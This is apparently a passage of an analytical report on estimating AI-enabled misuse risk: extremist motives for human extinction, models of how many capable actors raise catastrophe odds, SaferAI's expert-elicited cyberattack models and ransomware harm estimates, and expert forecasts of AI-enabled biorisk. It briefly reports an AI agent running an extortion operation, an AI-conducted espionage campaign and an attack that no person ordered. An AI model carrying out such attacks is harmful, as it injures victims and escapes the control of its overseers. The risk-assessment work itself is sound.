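Kallenborn and Ackerman describe terrorists who seek human extinction or the collapse of civilisation as a small and distinct subset of all terrorists. Among individuals, they expect a variety of motives, including extreme depression, delusions and private belief systems. For groups, whose members usually have to share a motive, they identify three plausible ideologies:

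- *Cathartic utopianism* is the belief that destroying a corrupt world will bring about a better one. Aum Shinrikyo is an example, as is the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord. Many believers only prepare for the end, and the danger comes from those who think they must cause it.
- *Extreme environmentalism* holds that humanity or its civilisation must go so that the rest of nature can flourish. A group called the Gaia Liberation Front described humankind as an "alien species", whereas Kaczynski and others like him would settle for destroying civilisation.
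- *Strong negative utilitarianism* gives priority to reducing suffering, which could make ending all human life seem an act of kindness. Kallenborn and Ackerman had not seen any violent group explicitly adopt it.

People with "apocalyptic" beliefs can have different aims, which lead to different plans. The radical environmental group RISE wanted a small band of enlightened revolutionaries to repopulate the Earth, so an attack that left the planet uninhabitable would have defeated its purpose. Estimating a single attempt rate for everyone with such beliefs would ignore these differences.

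The number of people who express such a wish is also a poor measure of how many would act on it. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself without hesitating if pressing a button meant that millions of people would die. Pressing a button takes a second, but the attempts that matter here could take months of secret work and might still fail.

Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that among 8 billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly decide to exterminate humanity. The risk also depends on whether any of them would be able to do it. If there were five such people and an AI adviser made a random million people capable, the chance that the million would include any of the five would be about 0.06%. But if anyone could consult the adviser, the five could seek it out, and the risk would depend on whether they could complete the work with its help.

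Catastrophic harm is difficult to cause alone, which is somewhat reassuring. A group of at least several people is currently more likely to succeed than one person, but few ideologies could persuade a whole group to try. An AI adviser could weaken this protection if it enabled one person to succeed without a group.

Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the likelihood of terrorists causing extinction or collapse to be extremely low in the near to medium term. They base much of that judgement on the capability such people would need, and they name AI among the advances that may lower the barriers. An analyst should therefore not treat their judgement as an attempt rate for a world in which expert help is common. An event can also pass Karnofsky's $100 billion test without threatening humanity. Some people who could cause a catastrophe of that size would have much more limited aims, so counting only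 those who want extinction would miss them.

### The many-actors argument

Even a tiny attempt rate leads to disaster eventually if enough people have the power to cause one. John Sotos's *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019) applies this idea to the survival of human and extraterrestrial civilisations. Sotos wanted to estimate how long a communicating civilisation lasts. This is one of the terms in Drake's equation, a formula for the number of extraterrestrial civilisations that might be communicating.

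In Sotos's model, the chance that a civilisation survives for y years is:

C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

E is the number of people or groups able to end the civilisation, and P is the yearly chance that any given one of them does so. P combines the attempt rate with the chance of success. When P is small, the chance C(y) that the civilisation survives y years is about e^(−PEy), and half of all such civilisations would end within about 0.69/(PE) years.

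If 10,000 people each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation in a given year, the chance that one of them had done so would reach 50% after about 69 years. With a million such people, it would take about eight months. If each of those million people instead had a one-in-a-billion chance per year, it would take about 700 years. The result depends only on the number of people multiplied by each person's annual probability, so in this model a thousandfold increase in the number of capable people leaves the risk unchanged if each becomes a thousand times less likely to cause the disaster.

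The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). According to his hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments have limited ability to prevent crime or to solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts more than a decade.

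Bostrom's best-known example is an imaginary history in which almost anyone could make a nuclear weapon. No single person could easily destroy civilisation, but he thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. He says this almost follows from the law of large numbers if a randomly chosen person has some small but appreciable chance of wanting to do it.

The estimate depends mostly on the average probability that a capable person will try. The law of large numbers implies that, among many people, the share who try will be close to this probability, but it doesn't establish what the probability is. Among a billion capable people, an annual attempt rate of one in a million would mean about 1,000 attempts a year, and a rate of one in ten billion would mean about one attempt a decade.

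Bostrom also considers how hard the act is. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear device, he thinks most cities might escape. If the same effort could kill billions of people, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. How many capable people it takes for the danger to become extreme therefore depends on the average harm each success causes.

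Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he responds to claims that small groups can do more and more damage with weapons, germs, computers and other means by writing that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who claims that the danger has been rising steadily. It applies less to a technology that suddenly makes many people capable of such damage, because past data would show no trend beforehand.

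### When the rate does not stay constant

Sotos assumes that actors decide independently, that E and P stay constant, and that near misses have no effect. He also considers subgroups with their own rates, people who acquire the skill in order to attack, and the possibility that defences catch up.

Even if the attempt rate is constant, an analyst who doesn't know it can get the wrong probability by averaging the possible rates. For example, a million people might be capable, with an annual attempt rate per person that is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attempt is almost 100% in the first case and 1% in the second, for an average of about 50%. Using the average of the two rates instead gives over 99%. Long-term forecasts should therefore calculate the probability for each plausible rate and then average the probabilities.

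Imitation makes attempts depend on one another. Bostrom argues that people are especially likely to consider a kind of attack once one has made everyone aware of it. If each attack inspired half an attack on average, the expected total, including the first attack, would be 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Imitation would then double the expected number of attacks without changing the chance that the first one occurs. In Sotos's model, a first success leaves nobody to imitate it, but failed or smaller attacks could still inspire others, which the assumption about near misses leaves out.

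Deterrence works best on people with something to lose. The experts in Amodei's account have careers and futures to protect, so fear of punishment may partly explain why they rarely attempt attacks. An analyst who applied their attempt rate to people with less to lose would underestimate how often those people try. Threats of punishment also do little to stop someone who expects to die in the attack.

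Detection depends on how long preparations take and how many people know about them. If the police had a 10% chance of discovering a plot in any month, a plot that took eight months would have a 43% chance of going undiscovered. An AI adviser that cut the time to four months would raise this to 66%, even if the monthly chance of discovery stayed the same. Lone actors also have no accomplices who might talk.

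Defences may improve after a first attack. Kallenborn and Ackerman expect responsible states and other actors to respond to dangerous technologies with tighter controls and counterterrorism. Bostrom similarly describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. A period of danger ends when protection becomes affordable or the technology is lost, so a rate that applies over ten years may not apply over a hundred.

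Suppose attacks occur at a rate of 0.1 a year until the first one, and new defences then cut the rate by 90%. Over 20 years, those defences would reduce the expected number of attacks from two to about one, but the chance of at least one would still be 86%. Learning from an attack therefore helps most when the first attack does limited damage. Amodei doubts that defenders can count on this in biology, because an infectious agent spreads by itself while vaccination and treatment take time to organise. Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that governments may overreact, for example by restricting research that would help in a natural pandemic.

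These effects push the estimate in different directions, and their sizes are uncertain. A constant rate is a reasonable starting point for the next few years, when laws, defences and public attitudes may not change much. It is much less credible for predicting how long a civilisation will last.

### When capability affects intent

An AI adviser may change both the number of capable people and the attempt rate. News of what AI can do may make the task look feasible to more people and give the idea to someone who would never have considered it. This news could also affect experts who were already capable.

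In the example with 990,000 reluctant newcomers, the expected number of attempts was 0.109 a year. If publicity about AI doubled everyone's attempt rate, that number would rise to 0.218, and the chance of at least one attempt in a year would rise from 10% to 20%. An analyst who combined an estimate of the number of capable people after AI with the attempt rate from before AI would miss this increase.

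The chance of success can similarly affect how often people try. If people try twice as often when an attempt is twice as likely to succeed, doubling the chance of success quadruples the expected number of catastrophes. A safeguard that made success less likely could then also reduce the number of attempts, if potential attackers knew about it.

People's beliefs about AI may matter as much as its actual abilities. Someone who wrongly thinks a chatbot can make up for a lack of skill may begin a plot that cannot succeed. This person is not a capable actor, so the plot is not counted in the formula, but the police still have to investigate it, and news reports may give others the idea. The number of plots could therefore rise before the number of capable people does.

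The two terms are also hard to separate for people who learn a skill because they want to use it. They decide to try before they become capable, so their attempt rate once capable is close to 100%. Averaging them with a million people who happen to be capable would give a rate that fits neither group. An analyst can estimate their attempts better by starting with the number of people who want to cause mass harm, then estimating how many would seek an adviser's help, persist and become capable. The analyst can then add these attempts to those expected from people who were capable for other reasons, without counting anyone twice.

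## The same method applied to cyberattacks

People attack computer systems every day, so an analyst can study real attempts instead of inferring an attempt rate from a few plots. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites an estimate that cybercrime causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Attackers also already use AI, so an analyst can compare a forecast with the following year's losses, which nobody can yet do for an AI-enabled pandemic.

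There are many records of cyberattacks, but they are of limited help. Criminals publicise their successes but rarely their failures, and victims may keep quiet to protect their reputation. Counts also depend on how an attempt is defined. One source counted 493 million attempts in 2022 to use ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's data until it pays. If about 3,000 criminals were responsible, each would have made some 450 attempts a day, so the figure probably includes every fraudulent email or automated probe.

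Recorded losses can be too high or too low. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) notes that a company may report revenue as lost when it has only shifted elsewhere, and that estimates may understate the harm to the company's suppliers and customers.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, led the 2025 study with contributors from RAND, Cisco and other organisations. The team sorted cyberattacks by attacker, target and type of attack, then modelled nine combinations. The last column below shows how expected harm changed when the team assumed attackers had the best AI of late 2025.

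| Attacker | Target | Aim | Expected harm with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Small and medium-sized firms | Divert invoice payments | Rises most |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Organisations with sensitive data | Extort money over stolen data | Rises |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Small and medium-sized firms | Sell stolen access to other criminals | Rises |
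| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks, shops and telecoms companies | Disrupt a service | Rises |
| About ten people with about $1 million | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransom | Rises |
| About ten people with about $1 million | Large firms | Ransom | Falls |
| Leading hacking organisation | Regional power company | Cause a power cut | Rises |
| Leading hacking organisation | Large power company | Cause a power cut | Rises |
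| Top unit of a leading state | Weapons manufacturer | Steal designs | Falls |

The models use the formula of Murray and colleagues: attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm. The chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each stage, because the models assume that an attacker who fails at one stage fails altogether. Experts estimated the chance of success at each stage for an attacker who had already completed the previous one, so the estimates can reflect some of the dependence between stages.

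The team left out scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference, so the increases in seven of the nine models don't show how often AI helps attackers in general.

Two pairs of models test whether AI lets the same attackers target bigger victims. In the ransomware pair, AI increased the number of groups attacking small firms but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. In the power company pair, the number of attackers rose more for large companies than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks rose less.

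### How a test score becomes a probability

The researchers first estimated a baseline for each model, using data mostly from years when AI was of little use to attackers. To estimate how each quantity would change with AI, they chose two benchmarks to represent what an AI system can do. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find.

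Experts estimated how likely a particular attacker would be to complete each stage of an attack on a particular target if an AI system could solve every task up to a certain level of difficulty. Their answers link a model's score to each term in the formula. For the late-2025 estimates, the team used scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. It assumed that attackers could use the AI without any safeguards.

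Some of these links are weak. The team used Cybench to estimate the size of ransom payments, although they thought the two were probably not closely related. Neither benchmark measures skill at deceiving people, which is central to the invoice fraud in the first model.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine made two rounds of estimates for the model of ransomware attacks on small firms, with a discussion led by superforecasters between the rounds. A full round required 50 best guesses from each expert, with ranges and reasons. According to SaferAI's own summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, work on this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

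For the other eight models, the team asked a language model to play five different experts, and one human expert reviewed the answers. The team also did this for the ransomware model, where it could compare the simulated experts' estimates with those of human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large when calculated from the human estimates. The team concluded that the simulated estimates might be systematically too low.

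The human estimates also had problems. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

The falls in two of the nine models are partly a result of the method. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline. For example, suppose the number of attackers is most likely 10, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 40. The team's formula for the average, (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum)/6, gives 13.5. If an expert keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls to 10. Expected harm then drops by about a quarter, even though the expert hasn't predicted that AI would deter any attackers.

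### A worked example: ransomware against smaller firms

The team published the full baseline for ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are groups of about ten people who lock a firm's data and threaten to publish it. They are affiliates, meaning they use ransomware from a larger criminal operator and share the proceeds with it.

To estimate the number of groups, the team started with 700 affiliates and narrowed them down:

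1. It assumed that about 200 were groups of roughly ten people.
2. It assumed that 40% of those, or 80, attacked firms of the right size.
3. It took 40% of those, or 32, to use both forms of extortion.
4. It took 29% of those, or about 10 after rounding, to enter networks in the way the scenario specifies.

Each share is uncertain, so the team gave a range of 1 to 40 groups.

The number of attempts was harder to estimate because few sources record failures. An estimate based on working time gave 150 attempts a year per group, and another based on the income a group would need to stay motivated gave 400. A third started from three or four successes per criminal per year, which implied 350 attempts per group, assuming a success rate of about 10% and ten people in a group. However, some of the records behind the figure for successes counted them per affiliate, which can be one person or a whole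 group. If that figure applied to groups, it would imply only about 35 attempts. The team settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

The model has nine stages at which the attack can fail. Their most likely chances of success range from 50% to 90%, and multiplying them gives:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 6.4%

For the harm, the team assumed that 30% of victims pay an average ransom of $550,000, or $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000, for a total of about $0.8 million. The baseline is therefore:

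10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The team checked its ransom estimate against a figure it had not used in the calculation. The ten groups would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all 3,000 or so ransomware criminals earned as much per person, they would collect $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated the total for 2024 at $813 million. That supports the ransom estimate, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the harm. The recovery costs come from surveys in which Sophos, a security company, asked firms about their most significant attack, so they may overstate the average.

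The table compares the baseline with the simulated experts' estimates for two levels of AI. In each column, the annual harm is the product of the four rows above it, calculated before rounding.

| Quantity | No AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
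| Harm per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Annual harm | $102 million | $258 million | $590 million |
| Most likely annual harm in the simulation | – | $103 million | $196 million |
| 5th to 95th percentile in the simulation | – | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

Late-2025 AI multiplies the annual harm by about 2.5 when both columns are calculated the same way. The team's own result came from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation with values drawn from each range. Its most likely result was $103 million, almost the same as the baseline. Comparing these two figures would wrongly suggest that AI made no difference, because the baseline is a simple product rather than the result of a simulation.

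The simulated figure is lower because some of the ranges extend far below their most likely values. For example, the chance of success at one stage ranges from 10% to 92%. A low draw at any stage makes the product small, so low totals are common, but a few very high totals pull the average up. The 95th percentile for late-2025 AI is about 200 times the 5th, so almost any loss recorded in the next few years would fit the forecast.

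Most of the increase with late-2025 AI comes from a higher chance of success. The number of groups, which rises from 10 to 18, matters more with stronger AI. Across the nine models, none of the four quantities was consistently the main cause of the change, and the number of attempts per attacker never was.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar calculation, which adds up the marginal risk from each type of attack. It keeps the harm per successful attack fixed. This would make little difference in the ransomware example, where that harm rises by only about 12%, but it would be a serious omission if AI made very large attacks possible.

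### What NotPetya can and cannot tell us

None of the nine models covers a computer worm, which is malware that spreads from one machine to another by itself. The most expensive known example is probably NotPetya, which destroyed data around the world in 2017. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that NotPetya cost about $10 billion and WannaCry, another 2017 worm, about $1 billion.

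NotPetya is a severity anchor, a past event that indicates how much harm one successful attack can do. It did as much damage as 12,500 successful attacks in the ransomware model. If such an event happened once every ten years, it would add $1 billion a year to expected harm, about ten times that model's baseline. An estimate that covered only common attacks would then miss most of the expected harm.

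The anchor could easily have been higher. WannaCry was stopped after seven hours because its creators had accidentally included a way to switch it off. NotPetya's creators designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, but it still caused severe harm elsewhere. GovAI estimates that worst-case versions of the two worms could have cost about $100 billion, so an analyst could reasonably use an anchor ten times NotPetya's actual cost.

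The cost of NotPetya does not show how many people could repeat it. The American and British governments attributed the attack to the Russian military, which could pay skilled staff without needing a profit. A criminal group has to cover its costs and usually earns nothing from destroying data permanently. Even if more criminals became able to create such a worm, few of them might want to.

For the 2025 framework on emerging cyberattack capabilities, experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security specialist would need to replicate past attacks, including NotPetya, without AI. These estimates can show where AI would save the most effort, but an analyst still has to find out how many people have the necessary skill and money and would use them to destroy data.

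GovAI models capability, willingness and damage separately. It identifies one especially difficult component as the main obstacle to creating a worm like NotPetya. GovAI estimates that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop that component, the additional damage could plausibly reach billions of dollars a year.

GovAI also surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed the capability was widely available. If the chance rose from 5% to 15%, for illustration, the extra ten percentage points would add at least $1 billion to the year's expected harm. The survey was a small pilot, so its results are mainly a reason to study the possibility further.

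### Do losses grow with the number of attackers?

In the SaferAI models, twice as many attackers cause twice as much harm. This assumption is reasonable if each attacker can find new victims and earn as much as before.

The study found no apparent shortage of potential victims among the world's tens of millions of small and medium-sized firms. Attackers' time was a tighter limit, since an attempt takes one person about five days of work on average. AI that halved this work could in principle double the number of attempts. The simulated experts expected a much smaller rise, from 200 to 215 attempts, because more attacks would attract more police attention and require more equipment.

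Money laundering does not seem to be a major limit on cyberattacks at present. Services that disguise the origin of cryptocurrency charge 1% to 3%, according to figures in the SaferAI-led study. That fee is small, but it doesn't show whether these services could handle several times as much money. If they couldn't, some groups might give up even though AI had made their attacks more effective.

Higher profits could attract more attackers. With the most likely values in the worked example, late-2025 AI raises a group's yearly ransom income from about $2.1 million to $5 million, yet the simulated experts increased the number of groups only from ten to twelve. In a discussion of SaferAI's summary, one commenter objected that the number of attacks could rise sharply if attacking became very profitable, but also pointed out that defenders would invest more as losses grew and that attackers would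 run out of easy targets.

SaferAI's researchers agreed that such effects exist and said the biggest drawback of their models was probably that they were static. They could add links between profit, the number of attackers and the chance of success, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might make the more complicated model less accurate.

Recent ransomware data show why simple multiplication can fail. The number of active groups rose by 40%, from 68 in 2023 to 95 in 2024. But in Sophos' surveys the average cost of recovering from an attack fell from $2.73 million in 2024 to $1.53 million in 2025. If the number of successful attacks per group had stayed the same, these changes would have reduced total recovery costs by about a fifth. But attacks per group may have changed, since police disrupted LockBit, one of the largest ransomware operations,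 in February 2024, and its affiliates may have scattered into smaller groups. The number of groups would then have risen even if the number of criminals had not changed.

These swings also make AI's effect hard to detect. Average recovery costs nearly halved in one year for reasons that may have been unrelated to AI. A 2.5-fold increase in total harm would be only slightly larger than ordinary changes of this size, and an increase of 10% or 20% would be undetectable in the annual figures.

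### Defenders can use the same models

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that AI companies should weigh the benefits to defenders when they assess cyber risks, because many cyber abilities help defenders as well as attackers. The Forum is an industry body whose members develop advanced AI.

An analyst can include these benefits by adding a term to the formula:

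E = N × a × s × d × H

Here N × a is the number of attempts, s is the chance that an attempt using AI succeeds if defences stay the same, and d is the share of those successes that would still happen once defenders use AI too. Defenders' use of AI stops none of the otherwise successful attacks if d is 1, and half of them if d is 0.5.

In the worked example, late-2025 AI raised the annual harm from $102 million to $258 million. Defenders would have to stop about 60% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed to bring harm back to the baseline. If AI could solve every benchmark task, they would have to stop 83%.

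Stopping 60% may be easier than it sounds, because an attacker has to get through nine stages. If defenders cut an attacker's chance of success by a tenth at every stage, the overall chance would fall by 61%. Likewise, if attackers raised their chance by a tenth at every stage, their overall chance would be almost 2.4 times as high.

The value of d depends heavily on which firms adopt AI. Suppose 70% of firms use AI for defence, which cuts attackers' success against them by 80%, and the other 30% don't. If attackers keep choosing victims as before, d is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3, or 0.44. If they switch to the unprotected 30%, d stays close to 1 until those targets become scarce, and an average for all firms would overstate the benefit.

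The SaferAI-led study left this term out because its researchers expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. *A Mythos moment?* (BIS Bulletin, 2026) also suggests that the balance of costs may favour attackers, although it gives its authors' views and not those of the Bank for International Settlements. It says that the medium-term effect depends on economic incentives, who has access to the best tools, and who has the computing power to run them. It also says that organisations must quickly adopt advanced AI to find and repair flaws in their software.

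Timing matters because finding a flaw doesn't fix it. If AI helps developers find thousands of flaws but their customers take months to install the repairs, d may improve slowly. It could exceed 1 for a while if attackers learn about flaws from the repairs and exploit them before customers update. In the long run, the same effort could leave fewer flaws to exploit.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

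In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic said that the AI carried out most of the work with limited human direction, and that the group succeeded in a small number of cases.

This is evidence that AI can save a capable attacker a lot of labour. It doesn't show that AI created a new capable attacker, since a state-sponsored group could probably have hired people to do the work. It also gives only a rough idea of the chance of success. If three of 30 attempts had succeeded, the rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 27%. Without a record of the same group's attempts before it used AI, an analyst can't tell whether that rate was an improvement. Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models, so it can't count all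 such campaigns.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models' abilities under controlled conditions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best models of 2023 could complete cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year of experience, and that in 2025 models began to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. This makes it more plausible that AI could turn novices into capable attackers, but these tests, like the biology benchmarks, don't measure how well people perform when using the models.

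Insurance claims come closer to measuring actual harm. *AI is reshaping cyber risk*, by the cyber insurer Resilience, covers the company's claims for the first half of 2026. It found that AI was making older methods much more effective, especially those that deceive people. Researchers had recently documented an extortion operation by an AI agent, but the most prominent AI attacks of the period did not appear among the claims.

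Resilience sells protection against these attacks and sees only its own customers' losses, but its finding fits the espionage case. Both suggest that AI has so far mainly helped people who were already carrying out attacks. In the formula, this means a higher chance of success or more attempts per attacker. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't indicate more human attackers either, since no person ordered it.

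The number of attackers could still be growing despite this evidence. Newcomers may attack people who have no insurance, and an insurer that sees more fraudulent messages usually can't tell whether more people are sending them. Arrests would be more direct evidence. If police increasingly caught people with no technical background who had relied on AI throughout an attack, that would suggest N was rising.

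## Checking the estimate and answering its critics

Nobody can test the estimated risk of a terrorist epidemic against a yearly record of losses, so an analyst has to look for weaknesses in other ways, such as varying the inputs, asking outsiders for their own inputs, comparing the result with independent forecasts, and stating in advance what evidence would change the estimate.

Righetti's estimate for GovAI went through most of these checks. It covers epidemics that lone actors start deliberately and that kill more than 10,000 people. Righetti divided the population into biologists with doctorates, science graduates and everyone else. For each group, he estimated the number of people, the share with the laboratory skill, the share who could do the rest without the authorities stopping them, and the share who would try in a given year. He then multiplied these figures by the chance that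 an attack grows into an epidemic and by the number of deaths. He estimated that, without added safeguards, AI that coached people through both the laboratory work and the planning would raise the yearly probability of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%.

### Varying the inputs

The simplest check is to change one input and hold the others fixed. When the inputs are multiplied together, those with the widest ranges add the most uncertainty to the result. Righetti put the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic between 10% and 40%, so this input can change expected deaths by a factor of four. He put the deaths per epidemic between 100,000 and 10 million, a factor of 100. Better evidence about deaths per epidemic would therefore narrow the estimate much more than better evidence about the chance of an epidemic.

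Changing one input at a time can miss what happens when two change together. Righetti's model gives about 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI help. If 10% of science graduates had the laboratory skill instead of 1%, the figure would still be below 10,000. If their attempt rate alone rose to one in a million, it would be below 33,000. AI could well raise both together. Adding the two separate increases to the baseline gives at most 41,000 deaths, but when Righetti changed both inputs at once, the model gave more than 100,000.

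An analyst should also vary the choices behind an input. Most of Righetti's sources implied an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. When he left out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. The average therefore depends heavily on how an analyst treats a few extreme cases that nobody has observed.

### Asking outsiders for their own inputs

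An author who chooses all the ranges may choose them too narrowly or overlook a reason to doubt them. In March and April 2025, six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model. He chose the experts from people he could reach, but looked for ones whose published views differed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, recommended the superforecasters without telling him the superforecasters' opinions.

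The review had four stages:

1. The reviewers read a draft of Righetti's reasoning. He advised them to spend about five hours on their forecasts.
2. They gave a low and a high value for each input, for each group of people, with and without the AI help.
3. They saw what the model calculated from their inputs, and could give a different final answer if they disagreed with it.
4. They read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own.

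The table shows the median estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Source | Yearly probability without AI help | Yearly probability with AI help | Expected deaths a year without AI help | Expected deaths a year with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
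| The six experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

The estimates of marginal risk differ more than the medians, which look close given how wide the ranges are. Marginal risk, the difference between the two medians for expected deaths, is 12,000 a year for Righetti, 6,000 for all the reviewers and 2,000 for the experts alone. Someone deciding how much to spend on safeguards would therefore get answers that vary sixfold, depending on whose estimates they used.

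The experts' medians are also hard to reconcile. The probability triples with AI help, but expected deaths rise by only 40%. Dividing expected deaths by probability gives 2.5 million deaths per epidemic without AI help and about 1.2 million with it, although AI help would not make an epidemic milder. This can happen when a study takes the median of each answer separately, because the medians may come from different experts. An analyst should also calculate the increase for each expert and take the median of those increases.

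Similar medians only weakly confirm the author's estimate, because the reviewers had already read it. People tend to stay close to a number they have seen, an effect known as anchoring. If the draft says 1% and a reviewer would otherwise have said 0.1%, being pulled halfway on a logarithmic scale would change the reviewer's answer to about 0.3%. A tenfold disagreement would then look like a threefold one. Eleven reviewers could all end up near the author's estimate this way even if it was wrong. The reviewers also used the same six-part model, so most of them would share any error in its structure.

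Righetti acknowledged the trade-off between giving people detailed information and anchoring them to it. One remedy would be to collect a first set of answers before anyone reads the draft. Because anchoring pulls reviewers toward the draft's estimates, their disagreement is more informative than their agreement. Some reviewers gave ranges for the same input that did not overlap, and the median expert thought AI help would raise the number of capable people to 350,000, about a third of Righetti's estimate of 981,000.

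### Comparing the result with independent forecasts

A panel that has not seen the estimate can provide a better check. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025) reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The panel estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change in 13 scenarios for AI abilities.

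These are the median expert's answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

| Scenario | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of experts on a virology troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to complete demanding laboratory work on a virus | 1.25% |
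| The same, with safeguards on AI and on the supply of synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

In the last two rows, safeguards remove almost 90% of the added risk, but the safeguards in the scenario are demanding. The leading AI models must be impossible to download, their protections must resist attempts to bypass them, and major economies must require suppliers to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% is a poor guide to the risk if people can download a model of similar ability.

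The baseline is compatible with the GovAI review, whose median was 0.1%. The panel counted epidemics from any human cause, which makes its figure higher, but only those with more than 100,000 deaths, which makes it lower. Many other pairs of numbers would also have been compatible.

The expert panel seems to have expected less risk from a given gain in skill than Righetti's model implies. The model adds about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly probability if AI gives another 10% of science graduates the laboratory skill and also helps with planning. The median expert on the panel added about the same, 0.95 points, but for a scenario in which AI helps half of all non-experts.

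The two studies are also not fully independent. Righetti is an author of both, he based some of his model's inputs on the panel's answers, and the superforecasters who reviewed his model had taken part in the panel.

In its other forecasts, the panel greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve on biology tests. Most participants expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI had probably also reached the level that the panel considered for long written answers on biological threats.

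Because the condition has come true, the median expert's answers, taken literally, imply a risk of 1.5% instead of 0.3%. But someone who expects a test score in the 2030s may imagine it alongside many other advances, and might give a different answer for a model that reached the score in 2025.

A later survey suggests that people did not update in this way. Parry and colleagues questioned their 77 forecasters after o3 had passed the test, and the median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%. The forecasters were different, and the event was slightly broader because it included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, if experts in general believed that the test score implied a risk of 1.5%, the later median should have been higher. People may be poor at predicting how a result will change their estimates.

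The later median also doesn't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1% or more.

### Saying in advance what would change the estimate

Forecasters can easily explain away a surprising result. They can guard against this by writing down beforehand how they would respond to each possible result. Parry and colleagues did something similar with the laboratory trial of novices described earlier. They asked people to forecast the trial's results and the outbreak risk, then three months later showed them the actual results and asked them to estimate the risk again. AI had helped much less than most forecasters expected. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

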